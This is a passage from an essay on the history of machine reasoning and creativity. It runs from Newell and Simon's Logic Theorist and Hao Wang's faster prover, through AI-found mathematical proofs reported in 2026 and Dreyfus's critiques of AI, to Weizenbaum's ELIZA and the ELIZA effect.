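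Russell was more welcoming. Simon (1956) wrote to him on 2 October and enclosed a paper about the program. Russell replied that he wished he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they spent ten years doing the work by hand.

### "Machines that think, that learn, and that create"

The blog Conversable Economist reprints much of a 1957 lecture in which Simon, speaking also for Newell, announced that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

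The forecasts about chess and mathematics were wrong by decades. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Simon's claim about the present was also bold. Besides the Logic Theorist, his evidence included a program that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", another that designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina. He admitted that there were still very few examples.

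Simon could call these programs creative because he and Newell did not think creativity was a separate faculty. *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (Newell and Simon, 1959) describes creative thinking as a special kind of problem solving. It produces something new and valuable, departs from accepted ideas, takes persistence, and starts from a problem so vague that part of the work is to formulate it. This account replaces an argument about inspiration with questions that researchers can investigate, and it omits the feelings that Jefferson had demanded of a machine poet. By the same standard, though, the Logic Theorist was barely creative. Newell and his colleagues gave it every problem as an exact formula, so it had nothing to formulate, and its rules did not let it reject an accepted idea.

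### Wang's three minutes

The logician Hao Wang thought the Logic Theorist was not even a good way to prove theorems. In the summer of 1958 he wrote three programs for an IBM 704. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) compared their results with Newell, Shaw and Simon's.

| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's first program |
|---|---|---|
| The 52 theorems | Proved 38 | Proved all in under 5 minutes |
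| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | About 6 seconds |
| Over 200 theorems from five chapters | Not attempted | About 37 minutes |

Reading and printing took up most of those 37 minutes, and the proving took less than three. The IBM machine was faster than RAND's, but not nearly enough to explain the 240-fold difference in speed on theorem 2.45.

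Wang's method explains the gap. Theorem 2.45 is "not-(P or Q) implies not-P". Wang wrote such a statement as two lists with an arrow between them, meaning that something on the left is false or something on the right is true. The program then removed one logical word at a time:

1. not-(P or Q) → not-P
2. → not-P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

An expression that begins with "not" loses the "not" when it crosses the arrow, and an "or" on the right splits into two entries. In the last line P is on both sides, so the line holds whether P is true or false, and the theorem follows. Every step removes a logical word, so the procedure must end. The result is a proof if every last line has the same letter on both sides, and any last line that doesn't gives a counterexample. The program therefore did not need to guess which step might help.

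Newell and colleagues had defended heuristics by comparing them with an exhaustive search that would have taken hundreds or thousands of years. Wang thought the comparison unfair because they had chosen a very inefficient algorithm. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that they had "failed even to kill the chicken". He also distrusted the word "heuristic", which people defined as the art of discovery but often used to mean only a method that might not work.

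### What the two sides were trying to show

Pratt suggests that Wang had a different aim from Newell and Simon. Wang wanted efficient ways to find proofs and was free to choose his own rules. Newell and Simon wanted to know how people solve problems, so they kept to the axioms that Whitehead and Russell had used and did not judge their program by its speed. They thought they had dissolved a mystery by showing that simple processes, suitably organised, could find proofs. They also thought the program resembled people in depending on hints and on the order of the theorems, since people too find a theorem easier to prove once they have proved the ones leading up to it.

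Wang's results still damaged the case made by Newell and colleagues, who had argued that brute force was the only fully specified alternative to their heuristics. Wang now had another. But his program is a poor model of a person doing logic exercises, because it never uses earlier theorems and so couldn't benefit from a hint. The experiments with theorem 2.12 therefore favour the Logic Theorist over Wang's program as a psychological model, but not over other programs that reuse earlier results, since a useful earlier theorem shortens the search for any of them.

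Wang wanted to find ways of "buying originality with plodding". He did not expect machines to imitate people in advanced mathematics, but thought that because they were so much better at handling masses of detail, they might find surprising results by taking "many new turns which man is not accustomed to taking". His second program, a small experiment in discovery, generated about 14,000 logical statements in an hour, tested them, and stored about a thousand theorems that it classed as nontrivial. Wang was disappointed because too many of these were trivial. The program could identify theorems but was bad at picking out the interesting ones.

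### The Robbins conjecture

The forecast of an important new theorem had to wait at least until 1996, and even then it depends on what we call important. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is

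not-(not-(x or y) or not-(x or not-y)) = x.

The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the question and passed it on to students, but nobody could answer it. In October 1996 EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and proved that the answer is yes. It combined equations to get new ones, used these to simplify others, and threw away any that grew too long.

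This was the kind of plodding Wang had in mind. The program had to find only part of the proof, because Steve Winker had already shown that it would be enough to prove that two elements with a certain simple relation exist. But EQP was a general program for reasoning with equations, and McCune had not put the missing part into it. Nobody knew whether the conjecture was true until the search finished.

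### The proofs of 2026

The systems behind the recent proofs are language models, which can write an argument partly in words, as a mathematician does. The models or their users can then translate the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Because this check rejects invalid steps, the model can try ideas that may be wrong.

Wang had suggested translating known proofs as a good first job for machines. In September 2026 Claude, a model made by Anthropic, did this for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof Andrew Wiles had published in 1995. Anthropic reported that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who held a five-year grant to do the same work, welcomed the achievement but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

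Other results that year answered open questions. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recorded OpenAI's announcement in September of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. On 6 October the company released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

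Subhash Khot made that conjecture in 2002. It concerns problems such as colouring the towns on a map when each road has a rule that pairs off the colours, so that the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one town in turn and following the roads. Khot conjectured that if the best colouring breaks 1 per cent of the rules, then with enough colours it is NP-hard to find one that obeys even 1 per cent of them. A fast method for this problem would then give fast methods for a huge family of others that seem to have none. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how rumours of the proof reached human experts in September, and how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own.

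On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of getting a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables give much longer sums, which still differ only in the determinant's minus signs. Those signs make cancellation possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a table with n rows in about n^3 operations. The best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2^n. For a table with 30 rows, the determinant takes about 27,000 operations and the permanent about a billion.

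Leslie Valiant conjectured that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix using only additions and multiplications takes more steps than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of steps, which grows at least as fast as e raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3). A fixed power n^k equals e raised to k log n, and however large k is, a constant times (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n, so no fixed power is enough.

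### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129, much less than 1,000, the square root of a million. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root.

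Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports recompiling all of it and finding that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checking program also accepted it. Such a check is useful only if the computer is given the right statement, as Gasarch (2026) had warned the month before in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that the checks also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly.

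On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter but still very long for a human reader. Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of several AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still did not prove thirteen of the statements it relied on.

Alpöge and Claude built on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a related problem about curves over finite number systems. The method counts how many times over a function is zero at a point, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the primes. They replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X links,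 which astonished Alpöge. Alpöge says that he chose the direction and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

### Are there new ideas in the proofs?

The best evidence of a new idea comes from the Unique Games proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a way of writing out a short answer at such length that a few random checks will expose a false one. Moshkovitz found that the proof used none of the standard codes. It "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help and cited earlier work without explaining why it applied. She sent these messages on the first night, when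 hardly anyone had understood the proof, but they are good evidence of novelty because she knew the existing work in the field.

The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP look less strange. Aaronson thinks that both shorten the computation in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". Contrary, the program that does the opposite of whatever Judge predicts it will do, uses the same trick. Any new idea must therefore be in the shortening. The two systems, which came from different companies, found similar arguments. Human mathematicians also often make the same discovery at about the same time, and we don't usually deny them credit for that reason, even though it might suggest that the idea was within reach of anyone who knew the literature well enough.

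In a paper posted the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a faster method for finding the minimum-weight network that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the paper's main ideas, and that they had verified and simplified those ideas. This statement is unusually credible because researchers have a strong incentive to claim ideas for themselves.

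In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He recalls that in March the mathematician Terence Tao expected such a problem to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was the most varied, with steps in 12 fields, and 29 per cent of its links joined different fields. This fits Tao's idea of a connection, but Zador sorted the steps automatically, partly by file name, and his count cannot show that any of the links was new.

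Zador's comparison of Claude's approach to Deep Blue's is misleading. Deep Blue won at chess by searching further than a person can, examining around 200 million positions a second. When Claude improved a bound on a related problem in August, it tried 650 ideas that failed, according to Scientific American, which is many for a person but very few for a computer. A system that succeeds after so few attempts must be choosing well what to try. Claude's search therefore resembles the selective search that Newell and Simon described, although Claude learned in training how to choose instead of following rules of thumb written by its programmers.

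Gasarch joked that AI was "merely combining known ideas" and writing them up badly, unlike most mathematicians, who have new ideas and write them up well. The joke is fair because much good human mathematics also combines known ideas. A critic who refuses to call that discovery would have to say the same about the work of many mathematicians.

### Did the machines discover anything?

The Logic Theorist discovered 38 proofs in the modest sense that a student discovers the solution to an exercise, by finding them without being shown them. With theorem 2.85 it went further and found a proof that Whitehead and Russell had missed, though the theorem itself was already known to be true.

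The recent proofs add to what people know. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted that the Unique Games Conjecture was true. Another of the October results answered a question Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, about whether the right classical aid would let a quantum computer carry out any quantum operation efficiently. The answer was yes, though most experts had expected no. This matters for Lovelace's objection because, while a language model's surprising sentence may come from a page its developers never read, a model that repeated prevailing opinion would have got this question wrong.

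The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as the result to watch. That makes it a much better test than a famous problem chosen afterwards, which a sceptic might suspect a company of publicising only because it happened to suit machines.

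Max Newman distinguished applying a method from inventing one at the Manchester seminar in 1949. Samuel's checkers program could only adjust the features he gave it, and EQP kept to the rules McCune wrote. The code in the Unique Games proof is the clearest case so far of a machine inventing a mathematical tool that experts did not recognise. If others who study the proof agree with Moshkovitz, the code will meet Jefferson's demand that a machine create concepts of its own. It would not meet his other demand, that the machine know what it has done, because a correct proof is no evidence of that either way.

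Zador reports that many mathematicians have called proofs of this kind sterile, because they settle a question without giving anyone new understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. This is a reasonable complaint about the proofs as they stand, but it is a weak reason to deny that the machines discovered them, because a discovery can be made before it is explained clearly.

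People still chose nearly all the famous questions. In some of the October results, the exact statement was new as well as the proof. One is a method for multiplying two tables with n rows each in about n^(9/4) steps, but researchers had been trying to lower that exponent for decades. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would "discover and prove" an important theorem, and he and Newell later counted formulating the problem as part of creative work. Machines can now prove important theorems, but there is much less evidence that they can do what Wang's second program could not: pick out, from the statements they might prove, the ones mathematicians would want to know.

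## Dreyfus on what computers cannot do

The systems that proved theorems in 2026 had learned which ideas to try without being given rules for choosing them. People have long asked whether such rules exist, for mathematics or for anything else people do well. The same question underlies one of the nine objections Turing considered, the argument from informality of behaviour, which holds that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) made a version of this argument famous. Much of what he wrote about rules has held up well, but most of his predictions about computers have not.

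### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing used traffic lights as his example. A driver who stops at red and goes at green has no rule for a faulty signal that shows both at once. She might decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may lead to another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every situation.

As Turing reconstructed the argument, anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, but nobody does, so people are not machines. He did not accept this reasoning, which would also prove that a dog is not an animal, because cats are animals and a dog is not a cat.

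Turing suspected that people were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can know and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Anyone whose life obeys a complete set of such laws is some sort of machine, whether or not he follows any precepts. A critic would therefore have to show that no complete set of laws exists, and failing to find one does not show that. Turing's example was his small Manchester program, whose replies were baffling even though it had a complete set of rules.

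Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, granted that this was a good answer, but pointed out that "behaviour" can mean either bodily movements or meaningful actions. When a pupil raises her hand, physics presumably governs the movement of her arm, but no law of physics describes asking permission to speak. AI researchers were trying to write rules about actions, and the success of physics is no reason to think that a complete set of such rules exists. Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the chemistry of a brain, but it would then be calculating with facts about chemicals, not with whatever the person was thinking about.

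### Four assumptions

Brey (2001) reports that RAND hired Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked with computers there, to assess the research that Newell and Simon were leading. The resulting report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), was not what they had hoped for. Dreyfus compared the researchers to alchemists, who had so much success distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he saw quick success with easy cases, followed by a standstill.

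In the 1972 book Dreyfus asked why the researchers remained so confident, and attributed four assumptions to them.

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on/off switches. A nerve impulse resembles a binary digit because it either occurs or doesn't. But if a nerve signals the strength of a touch by how many impulses it sends each second, the information is in the rate, which can vary smoothly, so the brain is working as an analogue device. Dreyfus added that even a digital brain might be a large network of randomly connected neurons. A computer could simulate such a network, but the program would contain no rules of thumb like those in the Logic Theorist.

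The psychological assumption is that the mind applies rules to pieces of information, often unconsciously. Dreyfus's best example against it comes from a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player first noticed that his opponent's Rook was undefended, and only then worked through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He asked why, if the player had found the Rook by rapid unconscious counting, he did not go on counting unconsciously until the best move popped into his head. It is a good question, though a brain could have reasons to use a fast, rough method first and a slow, exact one afterwards.

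The epistemological assumption is weaker. On this view, people may follow no rules, but rules could still describe whatever they do and enable a computer to do the same. Dreyfus's example was riding a bicycle. Polanyi, who thought that a mind could not be fully specified, had used the same example before him. A cyclist stays up by steering along a series of curves, and for a given lean the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius should be about 10 metres at 3 metres per second and about 42 metres at twice that speed. Cyclists don't calculate this, and Dreyfus thought the formula describes what a successful rider achieves, but not how to achieve it from one moment to the next.

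The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which a programmer could state without mentioning the others. Dreyfus had already given a counterexample in 1965. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, on whether capturing it would expose the attacker to checkmate, and on who is winning. Some of these factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger.

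### Context, relevance and the body

Dreyfus took his main example of context from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who had come to doubt that it could succeed. In the example, a boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could work this out except by a special trick that would fail on the next example, since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that the words of a text help fix each other's meanings, so a machine that had to know what all the other words meant before it could settle the meaning of any one of them could never begin.

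Dreyfus illustrated the problem of relevance with a bet on a horse race. A machine could consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the race might depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody could list every such possibility. People keep them at what Dreyfus, following William James, called the fringes of consciousness. We are vaguely aware of things there without attending to them, as with a clock whose ticking we notice only when it stops. Dreyfus argued that a machine must either examine every possibility and never finish, or leave some out and sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

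This example is weaker than it looks, because people also overlook things when they bet on horses, and most of them lose money. Dreyfus had better evidence in a planning program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. The program first solved a simplified version of a logic problem and then filled in the details. To simplify the problem, it ignored small changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P", and kept large ones, such as turning "P or P" into "P". But the programmers had already done the part that took insight, by classifying eight of the twelve permitted operations as essential and four as inessential.

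Dreyfus thought that people find their way about because their bodies have needs and can move. He argued that we often feel a need first as a vague dissatisfaction and discover what it was only when something relieves it, so a programmer could not list our needs in advance as goals. On the radio in 1952, Braithwaite had made a similar point about appetites. In a 1967 article, Dreyfus used table tennis as his example of a bodily skill and doubted that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could move fast enough to play.

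### The game against Mac Hack

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He also recalled that in 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. He made both statements about existing programs, to show how far the field was from the computer chess champion that Simon had forecast for 1967.

In 1967 the MIT researcher Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new chess program by his MIT colleague Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost badly. Papert (1968) recalls in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that a newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with the phrase about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. In 1972 he made the same complaint about Alvin Toffler, who had written in his bestseller *Future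 Shock* that Dreyfus claimed no computer would ever play even amateur chess.

Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but he went further elsewhere in the 1965 paper. He wrote that the boundary of what digital computers could achieve "may be near", and argued that chess programs should soon reach it because they need some definition of danger. If the definition is crude, the program will play crudely, and if it takes everything into account, the program will go round in a circle and not play at all. Mac Hack had a crude definition and still played well enough to beat Dreyfus. This was a modest achievement, since Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur", but it was more than his paper had led readers to expect.

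Papert used the game to pose a dilemma for Dreyfus over whether the chess program Mac Hack was a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not world champion, then he had no reason to call researchers deluded for hoping only for ordinary human competence. If he said yes, then his method for finding the limits of what computers could do had failed for chess, and nobody should trust it for translation or vision.

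Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had claimed that a machine could calculate far enough ahead in checkers, supposedly by exploring all possibilities for as many as twenty moves, but not in chess. Papert estimated that a player has about 7 legal moves at each turn in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead therefore means about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess, a large difference but one that a faster computer can overcome. Nobody was exploring all possibilities in checkers to a depth of twenty moves, which would mean about 8 × 10^16 sequences and take ten months for a single move even at three billion sequences a second. Twenty moves was only the upper limit on how far ahead Samuel's program looked.

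Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack did not show that people play chess by following rules or counting out moves, and Papert did not claim it did. Papert thought that people can learn little from introspection about how their own brains work, and nothing about how a machine must work to get the same result.

Dreyfus made his worst mistake about chess after his game against Mac Hack. In 1972 he wrote that the program seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", and that the limitations of digital computers made this "just what one would expect". Deep Blue's victory in 1997 refuted that expectation, but it won by counting out possible moves, so a reader could still believe that only people zeroed in on promising ones.

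### Neural networks and two separate theses

In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother looked back on AI and described two traditions. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used statistics, took learning as its model, and tried to simulate networks of neurons. Such networks had recently become popular again after long neglect.

When Dreyfus republished his book in 1992, as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he treated the attempt to build general intelligence from hand-written rules as a failure. He was more interested in networks, because they could behave sensibly without anyone first working out a theory of the task, as he had always said people do. But he expected them to have trouble generalising. Any set of examples fits many different patterns, and the pattern a network learns may not be the one its trainers have in mind. In an article that year,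 he and Stuart described a network that learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It failed on new pictures because the tanks had all been photographed on one kind of day and the empty woods on another, so it had learned to recognise the weather. Nobody has traced the experiment, and it may be a legend. Dreyfus thought that generalising as people do might require a structure like the brain's, human needs and emotions, and a body that can move and get hurt.

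By then he had separated two theses that he had conflated in the 1960s: that explicit rules cannot capture human skill, and that digital computers cannot acquire it. The second follows from the first only if a computer must have rules about the skill. A neural network does run on explicit rules, which Turing's clerk could carry out with pencil and paper, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about Rooks or playpens. In Turing's terms, they are more like laws of behaviour than rules of conduct.

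### Skills that nobody wrote down

Chess gives the clearest evidence against the second thesis. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a network that scores each legal move in the current position without looking further ahead, then plays the one with the best score. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The network learned from positions that an ordinary chess program had scored by searching, so its training involved plenty of counting out, but it does no counting out when it plays. However it picks out promising moves, it does so on a digital computer and without rules of thumb from its programmers.

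A 2025 experiment fits Dreyfus's view better. Lisa Schut and colleagues, also at DeepMind, searched AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, for ideas missing from human games. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, together with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. The researchers taught by example because they had no neat rule to offer, and Dreyfus had written in 1965 that people usually learn informal skills this way.

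Language models have overcome the difficulty that Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel saw in the playpen example. A model represents each word by a long list of numbers and revises all the lists together in many rounds. "Box" and "pen" therefore influence each other, and the model doesn't have to settle the meaning of either word first. Nobody had to list the sizes of boxes and pens, because the model learns such facts from text. Claude's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean is a harder case, because mathematicians leave a great deal to context when they write for each other, and Claude had to make all of it explicit.

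Computers have had more trouble with relevance. In work presented at a 2025 conference, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Those models are old now, and the mistake does not show a limit on what computers can do. The proofs of 2026 required a much finer sense of relevance, because at every step there were countless true statements that would not have helped.

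The thesis about rules has held up much better. For decades researchers tried to write down how people translate and recognise objects, but the systems that now do these things best learned from examples. This is good evidence that people cannot state the rules a machine would need for these tasks. It is weaker evidence that no such rules exist, because a trained network may contain something like rules that nobody has extracted. Rules can also sometimes match human performance without describing how people achieve it, as Deep Blue did in chess with a scoring formula that its builders had largely written by hand.

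### Does intelligence need a body?

Dreyfus was wrong about table tennis. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. Papert had called the speed of a mechanical arm a routine technical problem, and he was right that reading philosophers would not settle it.

Household work is a better test of bodily skill, because no two kitchens are alike. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described a robot, controlled by a single network, that could put away dishes and tidy bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The company had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots working in roughly a hundred homes, but more than 97 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other robots and web pictures and text.

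Defenders of the embodiment claim should now give up the idea that a system without a body cannot master language, chess or mathematics. A better defence is that language models learned what matters from text by people with bodies, who wrote about what they needed, feared or enjoyed. If so, the models should do worst on what people have recorded least well, which is how things feel and how to handle them. Qihui Xu and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, when they compared people's ratings of some 4,400 words with those of several language models. The models' ratings were close to people's on matters such as how emotional a word is, less close on the senses, and furthest off on which parts of the body we use to deal with a thing.

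Turing had an early answer to this kind of argument. He thought that a child machine could do without legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller is a poor example of a mind without a body, since by her own account she understood what a word was when her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other.

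The best answer is that the models' knowledge is borrowed but not second-rate for that reason, since people also borrow most of what they know. A historian can understand a siege without having starved in one, and we judge her by whether she can say something true about sieges that she did not find in her sources. The 2026 proofs pass a similar test. Where the written record is poor, other data can help. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text were closer to people in their ratings of how things look. The household robot also coped better with unfamiliar objects when its training included web material, so it could use what people had written and photographed to guide its movements. Dreyfus had expected bodily skill to come first and make the rest possible.

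This answer shows that a digital computer can have a body in the sense of cameras and a gripper, but such a body does not give the computer needs. The household robot puts the dishes away because people chose that task and rewarded success at it, not because it needs clean plates. Dreyfus thought that a machine without needs of its own could not tell what was relevant. He seems to have been wrong about that, since goals chosen by people have been enough. Skill alone does not settle the separate question of whether anything can matter to such a machine or, as the philosopher John Searle would ask, whether it can mean anything by its words.

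## ELIZA and the Turing tests held in practice

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers overrated their programs. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, found that ordinary users could overrate a program too. His program ELIZA held typed conversations like a psychotherapist. Its methods were simple enough to explain in a few pages, yet some people who talked to it refused to believe that it was a machine. Since then, organisers of contests and experiments have measured how often judges take a program for a person. Judges now make this mistake more than half the time with some language models.

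### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum (1966) compared his program ELIZA to a foreigner with a good ear but little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". To seem sympathetic, he replies, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He doesn't need to know what "unhappy" means, because almost anything that follows "I am" can also follow "How long have you been".

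ELIZA takes its rules from a script, which anyone can rewrite without changing the program. The therapist's script lists keywords, some of which have a rank. If a sentence contains several keywords, the one with the highest rank determines the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", for example, "everybody" outranks "I", so the reply is a question about whom the user has in mind. Each keyword has one or more patterns for cutting a sentence into parts (decomposition), and each pattern has several recipes for building a reply from those parts (reassembly).

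With the published script, the program handles the sentence "My mother takes care of me" as follows.

1. It reads from left to right and finds the keyword "my", which has rank 2. Nothing else in the sentence outranks it.
2. As it reads, it swaps the pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". The text is now "your mother takes care of you".
3. It tries the first pattern listed under "my": any words, then "your", then any words, then a family word, then any words. The script labels "mother" as a family word, so the pattern fits. Parts 1 and 3 are empty, part 2 is "your", part 4 is "mother" and part 5 is "takes care of you".
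4. The pattern has four recipes, which the program uses in turn. It used the first, "Tell me more about your family", for the previous sentence. The second is "Who else in your family" followed by part 5.
5. It prints "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU".

The reply sounds attentive, but the same rule would turn "My mother died last week" into "Who else in your family died last week".

The most impressive reply in Weizenbaum's sample conversation, which a reader could easily take for a therapist's insight, depends on one more device. Whenever the keyword "my" determined a reply, the program also built a second reply and stored it. Near the start, the user had typed that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she typed only "Bullies", which contains no keyword, so ELIZA printed the oldest stored reply, a question about whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making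 her come.

*ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that a team found ELIZA's original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again. With a corrected copy of the published script, the program reproduced the sample conversation except in two places, so Weizenbaum cannot have improved the conversation much for publication.

### Weizenbaum's purpose and his alarm

Weizenbaum explained how ELIZA worked in the hope that readers would stop seeing it as intelligent and regard it as a curiosity. Turing had predicted that people would react this way to any machine whose workings they understood.

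In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a tool for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what a machine writes, and never meant to build a chatbot. In 1962 Weizenbaum had published an article, "How to make a computer *appear* intelligent", about a program for the board game gomoku. He was less interested in the program's strategy than in the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" it created. The 1966 paper supports Shrager's reading, since Weizenbaum proposed making ELIZA gradually worse to find the point at which people stopped believing in it.

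Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. A user who assumes the same of ELIZA supplies the understanding that the program lacks. Weizenbaum's test of understanding was whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told. ELIZA could not, partly because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. He wanted a later version to reveal its misunderstandings instead of hiding them, so that people could correct it.

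*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) added that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. That year Weizenbaum also described how his secretary asked for some time with ELIZA and, after a few moments, asked him to leave the room. He told the story as evidence that the program sustained its illusion well.

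By 1976, when Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, people's reactions to ELIZA alarmed him. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists three that had shocked him: people wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, therapists suggested automating therapy, and some people believed that the program had solved the problem of understanding language. He wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

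The tendency to credit a program with more understanding than its workings justify is now called the ELIZA effect. Some of Weizenbaum's examples are better evidence for it than others. Anyone who thought ELIZA had solved language understanding was plainly wrong about the program, but his secretary may have believed nothing false, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. People can also feel understood by a program even when they know how it works. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recalls that OpenAI's head of safety talked to ChatGPT's voice mode about stress and wrote afterwards that she "felt heard & warm". She presumably knew she was talking to a language model, so "delusional" would be the wrong word for her.

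### Did Weizenbaum change Turing's question?

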